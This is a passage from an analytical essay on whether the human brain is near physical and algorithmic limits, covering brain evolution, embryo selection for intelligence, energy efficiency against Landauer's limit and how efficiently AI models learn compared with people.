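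Brains could also have grown because energy became easier to get, without any improvement in their algorithms. If meat and cooking gave human ancestors more calories for the same effort, they could have supported larger brains even if each extra gram of brain brought less benefit than the last.

Social competition weakens the inference further. Bostrom and Sandberg describe how peacocks evolved enormous tails because peahens prefer them, although the species would probably be better off with a less burdensome signal. Intelligence may have evolved in a similar way. If the cleverest person in a group wins the most mates and allies, a tiny advantage over rivals can bring many more children while hardly improving anyone's ability to solve other problems. Yudkowsky accepts that this would inflate the apparent returns to intelligence, since there is no extra reward for being slightly better than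 a rival at working out how a protein folds.

Accumulated culture makes it hard to judge how much ability the larger brains added. Unlike chimpanzees, people have been to the Moon, but they also have language, writing and a far larger population. Humans with brains about as large as ours lived for more than 100,000 years without farming or writing. Much of the gap in achievement may therefore come from gaining the ability to build on what others have learned, a change that happens only once. Püschel told Big Think that culture, technology, language and social life may have formed a feedback loop with brain growth. If so, the benefit of a better brain depended on the surrounding culture.

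Selection may not even have favoured larger brains as such. Mauricio González-Forero's *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* describes a mathematical model that reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven hominid species. In the model, brains expand because the genes that enlarge them also affect the development of ovarian follicles, on which selection acts. If that is right, larger brains are a by-product of selection for fertility and little evidence of the value of thinking. But other models may fit the data as well or better. KLI, a research institute in Austria, notes that confirming this account would at least require comparing it with models in which selection does favour cognition.

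Human brain growth also stopped. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, and ScienceAlert reports a dispute over whether human brains have shrunk in the last several thousand years. The size of the birth canal explains at most part of this, because some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survived giving birth to them. Yudkowsky concedes that the fitness returns to intelligence, or the cognitive returns to brain size, may have levelled off, which would explain why growth stopped.

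Yudkowsky has a better answer to the objection that humans were simply lucky. Intelligent observers exist only where intelligence evolved, so they would see a successful history even if success were extremely rare. Suppose thousands of people each have five hours to open five locks, and each lock takes ten hours or more on average. The few who succeed will typically have spent about an hour on each lock, even if some locks are much harder than others. In the same way, very unlikely steps in evolution should be spread roughly evenly over the history of life. The change from *Australopithecus* to modern humans took only a few million years, which is too short for a step of this kind.

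The fossils make it unlikely that some barrier stops intelligence from increasing between the chimpanzee and human levels. They provide little evidence about what lies above the human level, and none about how quickly engineers could get there.

### Why genetic differences remain

People's minds vary widely in ability even though they share the same basic design. John von Neumann did far more in mathematics than most mathematicians, with a brain that was not visibly larger than average. Bostrom and Sandberg cite a correlation of about 0.33 between brain size and cognitive ability. Brain size therefore accounts for about 11% of the variation in ability (0.33 squared), and some of that may reflect childhood nutrition or disease.

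Genes account for much more. The heritability of a trait is the share of its variation in a given population that comes from genetic differences. Researchers often estimate it by comparing identical twins, who have nearly the same DNA, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the variants on which people differ. In a study of 11,000 pairs of twins, Claire Haworth and colleagues (2010) found that the heritability of general cognitive ability rose from 41% at age nine to 66% at seventeen. For calculations, 50% is a reasonable round number.

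No single common genetic variant makes a large difference to intelligence. Jeanne Savage and colleagues (2018) compared the DNA and test scores of 269,867 people and found 205 regions of the genome linked to intelligence, almost all with tiny effects. A polygenic score adds up a person's variants, weighting each by its estimated effect. The score Savage and colleagues built explained at most 5.2% of the variation in intelligence.

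This pattern is evidence against the argument that selection has already fully tuned human minds, since full tuning would have left little harmful variation. New mutations arise in every generation, and selection removes those with small effects very slowly. By Yudkowsky's formula, a new mutation that raises fitness by 0.001% has a one in 50,000 chance of spreading through the whole population. The average person therefore probably carries many variants that slightly reduce intelligence and bring no benefit. Human brains are not even at a local optimum, since replacing some of those variants would improve them without changing the basic design.

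Other variants have survived because they bring a benefit. One version of the APOE gene raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but also reduces childhood diarrhoea and may protect the developing mind. Nobody knows how many of the variants that lower intelligence have such advantages.

### Choosing among embryos

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation could in principle choose the embryo with the highest polygenic score. If scores are normally distributed, the highest of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the gain depends on how widely the embryos' scores vary.

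IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so its variance is 225. If heritability is 0.5, genetic differences account for about 112.5 of that. Roughly half of the genetic variance lies between families and half between children of the same parents, which leaves about 56.25 among the embryos. The genetic standard deviation among them is therefore about 7.5 points, and 1.54 times 7.5 is about 11.5 points.

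Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2014) reached the same figure in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*. They also estimated that choosing from 100 embryos would add about 19 points and choosing from 1,000 about 24, so the last 900 embryos would add only about five. Even so, if everyone's IQ rose by 11.5 points, the share of people above today's 145 would grow about tenfold, from about 0.13% to 1.3%.

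All these figures assume a perfect score, which nobody has. A score that explains 5% of the variance captures 11.25 of the 225, and half of that, about 5.6, lies within families. The standard deviation among embryos is then about 2.4 points, so the best of ten would gain about 3.7 points. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated an average gain of only about 2.5 IQ points with the technology of the time. They also checked scores for height, which are much more accurate, in large families with adult children. In most families, the child with the highest score was not the tallest.

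Genetic scores have improved since researchers began using data on years of schooling, which are available for far more people than IQ scores. James Lee and colleagues (2018) used data from 1.1 million people to build a score that explained 7–10% of the variation in cognitive test performance. By the same calculation, using it to choose the best of ten embryos would add 4.3 to 5.2 IQ points. In October 2024 the *Guardian* reported that the American company Heliospect Genomics was advertising gains of more than six points. With ten embryos, a six-point gain would require a score that explains about 13.5% of the variation.

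The real gain is likely to be smaller than these sums suggest, because scores predict differences between strangers better than differences between siblings. Parents who pass on variants linked to schooling also tend to provide a home that encourages it, so part of the score's predictive power comes from the home, which would be the same for all of a couple's embryos. In a study of three million people, Aysu Okbay and colleagues (2022) found that genetic effects on years of schooling were about half as large within families. The drop appears to be considerably smaller for cognitive tests. Some chosen embryos will also fail to implant, and the parents will then need to use one with a lower score.

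Embryo selection is a weak form of redesign that chooses among existing genetic variants. It requires a way to predict the variants' effects, but no understanding of how they work. With ten embryos to choose from, better prediction alone could raise the gain from 3.7 IQ points to 11.5.

Shulman and Bostrom also considered repeated embryo selection. A laboratory would grow eggs and sperm from the stem cells of the best embryos, combine them to make new embryos, and select again, completing several generations in a few years without any births in between. They estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos in each of five rounds would raise IQ by up to 65 points. By 2014, biologists had made working eggs and sperm from stem cells only in mice.

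### Minds far outside the human range

Stephen Hsu, a physicist who later co-founded a company that tests embryos, applied the same reasoning to the most extreme case. In *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming* (2014), he argued that a person with the favourable version of every relevant genetic variant might be about 100 standard deviations above average, which would correspond to an IQ of more than 1,000.

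Suppose that 10,000 genetic variants affect intelligence, that their effects are equal and add up, and that the favourable and unfavourable versions are equally common. Most people then carry close to half of the favourable versions, because chance differences nearly cancel out over so many variants. A person with all the favourable versions would be 141 genetic standard deviations above the mean, or about 1,500 IQ points if heritability is 0.5. If the favourable versions already make up 90% of the copies, the same calculation gives 47 standard deviations, or about 500 points. In both cases, combining variants that already exist in humans could produce changes much larger than the differences between living people.

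Animal breeders have achieved changes on this scale in other traits. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised chickens from breeding lines of 1957 and 2005 on the same feed. At eight weeks, the 1957 line weighed about 0.9 kilograms and the 2005 line about 4.2 kilograms. Selection had pushed the average weight far beyond the original range in half a century. The modern birds are prone to leg and heart problems, and farmers have to restrict the feed of breeding birds to keep them healthy and fertile.

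Hsu's sum assumes that effects are additive, meaning that each variant adds the same amount whatever other variants a person has. This assumption works well for people near the average, but there is no evidence that it holds for someone with thousands more favourable variants than anyone has ever had. A hundred variants that each slightly increase the growth of connections between neurons might each be useful alone but cause epilepsy together. Additivity could fail at 10 standard deviations or at 50, and there is no way to tell which from human data.

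Side effects are a less clear objection. In the study by Savage and colleagues, variants linked to higher intelligence tended to go with a lower risk of Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia and with longer life, but also with a higher risk of autism. On average, the side effects of small gains seem good. The evidence from chickens suggests that this may change as the gains become large.

Even if the biology worked, an IQ of 1,000 would be hard to interpret. IQ measures rank, and psychologists assign the points so that scores follow a normal curve. A score of 130 means that a person did better than about 98% of the population, not that they are 30% more intelligent than someone who scores 100. On that curve, the best of eight billion people would score about 195. A score of 1,000 corresponds to no rank in any possible human population, and Hsu himself doubted that scores have any meaning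 in that range.

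## The brain's hardware measured against physical limits

### Power, speed and computation

Watts and metres per second apply equally to brains and computer chips, unlike IQ scores. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, according to *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) cites a count of about 86 billion neurons. A neuron signals by firing a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down a long fibre called the axon and crosses junctions called synapses to reach other neurons. The brain has an estimated 10^14 to 10^15 synapses.

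Neurons are slow compared with computer chips. In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), the AI researcher Jacob Cannell puts their highest firing rate at about 1,000 spikes a second and the highest speed of a spike at 100 metres a second. On average, neurons probably fire no more than once a second. A chip runs at more than a billion cycles a second, and its signals travel at about half the speed of light. Both figures are roughly a million times the neuron's maximum.

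How much the brain computes is far less certain. Carlsmith estimates it mainly by counting the spikes that arrive at synapses. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, the total is 10^13 to 10^15 arrivals a second. If imitating the effect of each arrival takes 1 to 100 FLOP, a computer would need 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second to match the brain. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough, given the right software, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed.

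Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 is convenient for calculations, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction. Researchers have had a map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, they still had no simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. He also describes an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 1970s microprocessor. They found plenty of structure in the data, but not how the chip processes information. Carlsmith's figure is also an estimate of how much computation would be sufficient, and a better algorithm might do the same tasks with much less.

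### How close cells come to their own limits

Much of the evidence that the brain is near-optimal concerns how it uses energy. Levy and Calvert estimated in *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, uses only about 0.1 watts for computing and about 3.5 watts, or 35 times as much, for long-distance communication. *Brain power*, a commentary on their work, connects it to design principles that the neuroscientists Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin drew from decades of such research. If most of the energy goes to communication, a good design should use short wires, few messages and low-energy pulses.

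The wires are short. In 1994 Christopher Cherniak examined the eleven clusters of neurons along the body of *C. elegans* and found that, of about 40 million possible orders, the actual one needs the least wire. But when Marcus Kaiser and Claus Hilgetag (2006) moved individual neurons instead of clusters, they found many rearrangements that would have shortened the wiring substantially. They suggested that some long connections are worth the extra wire because they let signals cross the network in fewer steps.

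Another way brains save energy, according to *Energy efficiency and coding of neural network*, is sparse coding, in which few neurons fire at any moment. Suppose the pattern of firing among 100 neurons encodes a message. If exactly one neuron fires, there are 100 possible messages, so one spike carries 6.6 bits of information. If exactly 50 fire, there are about 10^29 possible messages, or 96 bits, but only 1.9 bits per spike. The sparse code carries less information in total but over three times as much per spike. Idle neurons also use energy, so the most energy-efficient code lies somewhere between these extremes.

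Henrik Alle, Arnd Roth and Jörg Geiger (2009) found that the electric charge that flows during a spike in certain axons of the rat brain is only about 1.3 times the theoretical minimum for changing the membrane's voltage.

Laughlin (2014), in *How does energy efficiency shape the organization of brains?*, called many of the constraints on neurons inescapable. Making the parts smaller would not help much, because axons may already be close to their physical limit, according to Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better*. In an axon thinner than about a tenth of a micrometre, a few membrane channels opening at random can set off a spurious spike. Faster signals need thicker axons, which take up more space. In an axon without insulation, speed grows with the square root of the diameter, so doubling the speed takes four times the diameter and sixteen times the volume. Thicker axons also push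 neurons further apart, so signals have further to travel and some of the gain is lost.

The Dutch neuroscientist Michel Hofman argued that increasing brain size has a similar problem, because a larger brain has to give a growing share of its volume to wiring and signals take longer to cross it. In his model, processing capacity peaks at a volume of about 3,500 cubic centimetres and then falls. That is about two and a half times the size of a human brain, so even in his model a considerably larger brain of the same kind would have more processing capacity. Other reasons must explain why selection didn't produce one.

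All these results compare the brain with other arrangements of the same cells. Jamadar (2025) calls the brain remarkably energy-efficient for its computational power, and it probably is for something made of salty water, fat and protein. But Levy and Calvert also compared a neuron's computation with the physical ideal and found that it falls short by a factor of 10^8. A spike may need little more charge than the membrane requires, but charging a membrane takes a lot of energy to send one bit.

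### Landauer's limit

The ideal comes from thermodynamics. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit must release a minimum amount of heat. Before the erasure the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it can only be 0. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow the total number of possible states to shrink, so the surroundings have to make up the difference by warming slightly. The minimum is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin:

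1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^−21 joules

One joule is therefore enough for about 3.5 × 10^20 erasures. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts would be enough for nearly 7 × 10^21 a second, or about seven million for every FLOP if the brain does 10^15 FLOP per second. The brain probably uses this energy very inefficiently. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel, a physicist, points out that most of the heat in a brain comes from processes unrelated to computing, such as cell maintenance. Even the nerves that carry a simple signal to kick a leg use far more energy than Landauer's limit requires.

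Applying the limit to chips requires an estimate of how many bits a FLOP erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) argues that an operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and outputs 8, so it erases at least 8. The paper assumes 10 to allow for intermediate steps and rounds the number of erasures per joule down to 3 × 10^20, which gives a ceiling of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. Chips in early 2025 achieved about 10^13 FLOP per joule, about 6.5 orders of magnitude below that ceiling.

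Chips have improved a little since then. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reports that the energy efficiency of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, chips of late 2026 should reach about 1.6 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, still 6.3 orders of magnitude below the physical limit.

| Hardware | FLOP per joule |
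|---|---|
| Brain, if it does 10^13 FLOP per second | 5 × 10^11 |
| Brain, if it does 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 |
| Brain, if it does 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 |
| Nvidia H100 chip (2022), 16-bit numbers | 1.4 × 10^12 |
| Leading chips of late 2026, from the trend | 1.6 × 10^13 |
| Limit of present chip technology, 4-bit numbers (Ho and colleagues) | 4.7 × 10^15 |
| Landauer's limit at room temperature, 8-bit numbers (Forethought) | 3 × 10^19 |

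If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, it is about three times as energy-efficient as the best current chips. Across Carlsmith's whole range of estimates, it is anywhere from thirty times less efficient to three hundred times more efficient. The comparison also depends on the numerical precision of the operations. Ho and colleagues assume that the energy of an operation rises with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation uses sixteen times as much energy as a 4-bit one.

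Chips built much as they are today will stop far short of Landauer's limit. Ho and colleagues estimated the minimum energy that transistors and the wires between them could need. A transistor must hold its state reliably against random thermal motion, which takes ten to a hundred times the Landauer minimum, and a practical chip switches at least dozens of transistors for every operation. The wires probably use even more energy, because the chip has to charge them each time a signal changes. The central estimate is that efficiency can rise about 200-fold from the H100's level, with an uncertainty of about a factor of five each way. This leaves out designs that keep memory and processing in the same place, as brains do, and designs that recover the energy of each switch. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle go beyond Landauer's limit, but nobody knows whether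 it is practical.

Counting only FLOP makes chips look more efficient than they are, because it ignores the energy used to fetch data. A brain stores what it has learned in the synapses that do the computing, while a graphics processor keeps most of its data in separate memory a few centimetres away. Cannell calculates that reading the 10^15 bits of a brain-sized network across that distance takes about 3,000 joules, so doing it a hundred times a second would take 300 kilowatts, or 15,000 times the brain's power. Processing many requests together reduces the energy needed for each one, because the chip can use each number several times after fetching it once.

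### The brain-efficiency dispute

Yudkowsky argued that the brain is about six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limit, which agrees with the table if the brain does 10^15 FLOP per second. Cannell's essay argues that this is badly misleading. If he is right, an AI that matches the brain will already have achieved most of the possible gains in hardware, leaving little further improvement to drive an intelligence explosion.

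Cannell raises the minimum in three steps. First, Landauer's figure of about 0.02 electronvolts per bit at room temperature applies only if errors don't matter, and he says that reliable switching needs up to 1 electronvolt. Second, he treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each using this energy to pass a bit to the next. The brain has roughly a billion metres of wiring carrying about 10 bits a second, so the wires alone need up to 1 watt. Third, he assumes that a synapse does a multiplication accurate to 8 bits by letting through about 100,000 charged particles, which comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt for the whole brain. Since he puts the brain's actual power at about 10 watts, he concludes that it is within about a factor of ten of the limit for its size.

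In 2023 an admirer of the essay offered a prize for checking it, and the tile model fared worst. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, objected that the voltage along a short wire rises everywhere at almost the same moment, so the wire does not copy a bit from tile to tile and Landauer's limit does not apply to each tile. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) also describes a counterexample from a commenter called spxtr. If 1 watt of signal enters 100 metres of a certain coaxial cable, 0.094 watts come out and the rest turns into heat. The cable can carry about 160 billion bits a second, so it loses about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of Cannell's minimum of 10. The example refutes the claim that this minimum is a law of physics, but it does not show how to build better small wires, because the cable is far too thick to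 use inside a chip or a skull.

The Berkeley engineer Eli Yablonovitch has pointed out that ordinary transistors need about half a volt to switch, while a receiver could read a signal on a wire at around a thousandth of a volt. The energy needed to charge a wire rises with the square of the voltage, so a switch that worked at the lower voltage could cut that energy by a factor of more than 100,000. There may be ways to build such switches. Laboratories have demonstrated possible parts, but no one has made them work in commercial chips.

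In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), a commenter called DaemonicSigil disputed the other two steps. Storing a bit reliably does take more energy, but a machine could recover most of it when it erases the bit. A computer also doesn't have to multiply by counting charged particles. Cannell's method takes about 6,000 electronvolts per multiplication, whereas the thermodynamic minimum for a digital multiplication is less than 0.32 electronvolts. Cannell replied that he had meant only conventional computers, which do not recover their energy, and agreed that he should have said so more consistently.

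Cannell had argued that a much smaller brain would overheat, but the critics pointed out that the calculation assumed it could cool only by radiation. Blood carries heat away from the brain, and engineers can use much colder liquids. Liquid nitrogen, at 77 kelvin, would also reduce the Landauer minimum to about a quarter of its value at body temperature. But even an ideal refrigerator would use as much energy as this saved, so cooling allows smaller hardware without reducing total energy use, unless it also makes better wires possible. Some superconductors, which carry current without resistance, work at that temperature.

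Cannell's best point still holds. Given cells, body heat and a 10-watt power budget, it makes sense for a brain to be slow. He estimates that the same brain would need 10 kilowatts to run a thousand times faster and 10 megawatts to run a million times faster. No animal could get that much power from food, but a data centre can easily supply 10 megawatts.

Byrnes doubted that efficiency per joule matters much. In the discussion under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), he imagined an AI that matches a person but uses 20 kilowatts, a thousand times the brain's power. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, that costs $2 an hour, less than the American minimum wage. The hardware costs far more than the electricity. Ho and colleagues calculate that running an H100 continuously for five years uses about $3,000 of electricity, while the chip sold for $30,000 in 2023. Cannell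 answered that the world's entire electricity supply could run only about 250 million AIs like the one Byrnes imagined. Energy would eventually limit their number, but these tireless workers would transform the world long before they reached that limit.

The organiser of the prize, who described himself as a layman in the subject, sympathised with Cannell at first but ended much more sceptical. His verdict seems about right. The brain may well be near-optimal for a computer made of cells, but thermodynamics allows machines that are orders of magnitude more efficient, and how much of that gain can be achieved depends on engineering.

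### Evolved and engineered devices

Other organs give some idea of how engineering usually compares with evolution. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, informally compared evolved devices with their engineered counterparts. Ajeya Cotra drew on his survey in a 2020 forecast of AI progress. She guessed that the first AI to transform the economy would need about 10^16 FLOP per second, ten times Carlsmith's value for the brain, partly because engineers' early designs are often less efficient than evolved ones.

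The first practical silicon solar cell, made by Bell Laboratories in 1954, was already more efficient than leaves. It converted about 6% of sunlight into electricity, and ordinary panels now convert more than 20%. Most crops turn about 1% of the sunlight that falls on them over a year into plant matter, and the theoretical maximum for most plants is about 4.6%. The comparison slightly favors solar panels, because leaves also store the energy as fuel.

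Engines took much longer to catch up with muscle. Muscle turns about 20–25% of the energy in food into work. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 turned less than 1% of the energy in coal into work, and Rudolf Diesel's engine reached 26% only in 1897. Electric motors are over 90% efficient, but that figure leaves out the energy lost in generating the electricity.

Cameras outperform the human eye on some measures but not others. The earliest surviving photograph, from about 1827, needed an exposure of at least several hours. By 1878 Eadweard Muybridge could photograph a galloping horse at moments too brief for the eye to catch. The best telescope sensors now record over 90% of the photons that reach them at some wavelengths, while only about a tenth of those that reach a human eye in dim light trigger a response. But the eye uses very little power, works in both starlight and sunlight,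 and begins to process the image before sending it to the brain.

In each of these cases engineers beat evolution on the measure they cared about most, after anywhere from a few years to nearly two centuries. But these are famous successes, and a fair sample would include more failures. No solar panel grows from a seed or repairs itself, and robot hands are still clumsy compared with human ones. Cannell attributes the engineers' successes to things living cells cannot use, such as rare elements, extreme heat and global supply chains. He thinks these mainly let engineers reach much higher concentrations of power, which are as useful in a fast processor as in a jet engine.

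## How efficiently brains and AI models learn

### The existence-proof argument

A brain that does 10^15 FLOP per second will have done about 10^24 FLOP by age thirty, since thirty years is about 10^9 seconds. Some people are expert physicists or programmers by that age. AI models use far more computation and read far more text to reach comparable skill. According to the existence-proof argument, much more efficient learners than today's models must be physically possible, because competent adults already learn that efficiently.

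The leading AI companies rarely publish how much computation they use, so figures for current models are estimates. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, a leading model of mid-2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The computation used in the largest training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year. If that continued, training the largest models of late 2026 took around 4 × 10^27 FLOP, or 4,000 times as much as the person used.

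The gap is wider when measured in words. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites evidence that children have heard about 50 million words by the age of five. A person who keeps hearing words at that rate, and later reads for an hour a day, takes in fewer than 500 million by thirty. Alibaba reported training Qwen3, an open model released in 2025, on 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). That is roughly 25 trillion words, at least 50,000 times the person's total.

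*But won't we run out of data*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the argument against the idea that a shortage of text will stop AI progress. It concludes that a shortage would delay AI companies only until someone invented a method that needs less data. That may be so, but the delay could be one year or fifty, because the brain proves only that an efficient learner can exist, not how hard it would be to find another.

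### Objections to the comparison

One objection is that estimates of the brain's computation are very uncertain, though this doesn't affect the comparison of word counts. Across Carlsmith's range, thirty years of learning takes between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP, and the largest models of 2026 use 40 to 400,000 times as much. If the brain does more than 10^21 FLOP per second, which Carlsmith thinks unlikely, a human lifetime takes more than 10^30 FLOP, and the models are more efficient learners by this measure.

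Another objection is that evolution did most of the brain's training. Cotra's 2020 forecast estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed about 10^41 FLOP. If that counts as pre-training, people learn extremely inefficiently.

But evolution could pass on very little information through the genome. The human genome holds a few billion bits, while a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers set by training) holds several trillion. Selection also can't have prepared anyone for calculus or programming, since even writing is only about 5,000 years old. A genome can hold a good learning algorithm and some useful starting assumptions, either of which would be valuable to AI researchers. So the objection doesn't refute the existence proof. It matters much more for estimating how much computation a redesign would need, because a search on evolution's scale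 would take more than ten trillion times the computation of a 2026 training run.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun has stressed how much children learn through their eyes. The two optic nerves contain about two million fibres. By the age of four, most children have been awake for 16,000 hours, so if each fibre carries one byte a second, they have received about 10^14 bytes, roughly as much data as 36 trillion tokens of text. Most of it is repetitive, because a room looks much the same from one second to the next. More importantly, children born blind receive none of this data, and they still learn to speak and can become experts. Sight therefore cannot explain how children learn from trillions fewer words than AI models do.

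The objection that models learn far more facts than any person is harder to answer. A single model can discuss Hungarian contract law, beetle anatomy and the history of Peru, and an unknown share of its training goes toward this breadth. A fair test would train a model on about as many words as a child hears, then examine it only on something every child learns.

### Language from a child's share of words

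The BabyLM challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, comes close to that test. Entrants train language models on fewer than 10 million or fewer than 100 million words. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes the fourth contest, which kept both limits and added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

The usual test is a set of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the dogs near the gate bark" and "the dogs near the gate barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual people score close to 90%, and the majority vote of a group scores 96%. Bazin and colleagues report that the best BabyLM model, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million.

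Models do worse on the rarer constructions that linguists find most interesting. To turn "the boy who is smiling can swim" into a question, a speaker must move "can" rather than "is", although "is" comes first. Children learn this reliably. In tests that Bazin and colleagues review, versions of GPT-2 did little better than chance at forming questions, and increasing their training data from 10 million to 50 million words did not help. Children reach roughly adult grammar on about 50 million words. They also hear each sentence only once, while the BabyLM rules now allow a model to go through its data ten times.

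So breadth of knowledge does not explain the whole gap. These models only had to learn grammar, and they still fell short after training on at least as many words as a child hears. Making the data more childlike has not consistently helped. Models trained on transcripts of conversations with children scored the same as models trained on equally small samples of Wikipedia, and putting simple sentences before complex ones did not reliably help. Bazin and colleagues infer that children and language models compute in different ways. This seems right, though we cannot tell from the scores alone what the difference is.

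Changes of design have helped models learn from less data. ELC-BERT, which won the first contest, reached 80% on the standard test with 10 million words, while GPT-2 reached 75% with 100 million. ELC-BERT learns by filling in gaps and can use the words on both sides, which helps on this test but makes it a poor model of a speaker. The results of its successor, GPT-BERT, are weaker evidence for the benefit of design, because part of its training text was Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks and stories written by a much larger model. GPT-BERT therefore benefited indirectly from the enormous amount of text that model was trained on.

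Children have a large advantage over BabyLM models in computation per word. By the age of five, a brain that does 10^15 FLOP per second has done about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. A model with 100 million parameters that reads 100 million words ten times uses about 6 × 10^17. The child has fewer words, but uses about 500,000 times as much computation per word as the model does over all ten readings, or about five million times as much as the model does in a single reading. Perhaps a model could also learn from less text if it did more computation on each word.

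In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha and colleagues fixed the training data at 200 million tokens and asked how good a model could get with unlimited computation. Enlarging the model and repeating the data eventually made its predictions worse, because it began to memorise the data. To fix this, they penalised large parameters about thirty times as heavily as usual, and trained several models independently and averaged their predictions. They estimated that the combination could match the standard method with about a fifth of the data. Training one much smaller model to imitate the group kept most of the benefit.

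Other researchers changed the training task. Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues reported in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) that models trained to restore randomly hidden words keep improving over many more repetitions of the same text than models trained only to predict the next word. A model trained to restore hidden words won the 100-million-word track of the 2025 BabyLM contest.

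A fivefold reduction in text is small compared with a 50,000-fold gap. But these results come from a few early attempts by small groups, and until recently AI companies had little reason to look for such reductions because they could easily get more text.

### New games without instructions

A trained model may need very little experience to learn something new. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests this with 135 small computer games that have no instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, the rules and what counts as winning.

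The score depends on how many actions the player takes. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the formula for each level:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

An AI that completes a level in as many actions as the human baseline scores 100% on that level, and one that takes twice as many scores 25%. Using fewer actions than the baseline can raise a level's score to at most 115%, but the score for a whole game cannot exceed 100%. Later levels count for more than early ones. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so an AI can reason for hours between moves without losing points.

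The human baseline comes from members of the public playing each game for the first time. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests of 458 people in San Francisco. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it, so it excludes everyone who got stuck. On the 25 games with public results, people finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%), and two of the games had only two winners each. When ARC Prize says that humans can solve every game, it means that at least two people solved each one. A typical participant would score well below 100%.

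In March 2026 the leading AI models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3. By July GPT-5.6 had reached 7.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes scores of 70.3% and 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely repeated jump from 7.8% to 99.9% mixes the two setups. The rise on the standard setup alone, from under 1% to 70.3% in eight months, is still large.

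In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. This change to the surrounding software, with no change to the model, raised Astra's best score by 37 points. The run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 in the standard setup. The change counts as a redesign under the definition used here, but it mostly removed a handicap, since a person does not forget a line of thought after every move.

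On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI even after AI learned to finish the games. Smaller systems have also become good at the games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an open model that scored 75.56% on a public leaderboard with a single graphics processor. It learned each game without any change to its parameters, by testing guesses about the rules and keeping files of what it had confirmed and ruled out.

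The best models can therefore learn a new game from less experience of that game than most people need. This does not make them more efficient learners over a lifetime, because the score doesn't count the trillions of words a model was trained on beforehand or the computation it uses between moves. The score also leaves out a human player's upbringing, but that involved far fewer words. The games are also well defined, with fixed rules and a definite goal. People's remaining advantage seems to be mainly that they need much less to become generally capable in the first place, and BabyLM comes much closer to testing this than ARC-AGI-3 does.

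### An estimate of the ceiling

If human learning is more efficient than AI training, how far above human learning is the limit? Davidson and Houlden (2025) try to answer this most explicitly, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They start with the first AI that can fully automate AI research, which they define as one that could replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 copies of the AI, each as able as the researcher and thinking 30 times as fast. They ask how much more efficient that AI's training could become before software could improve no further.

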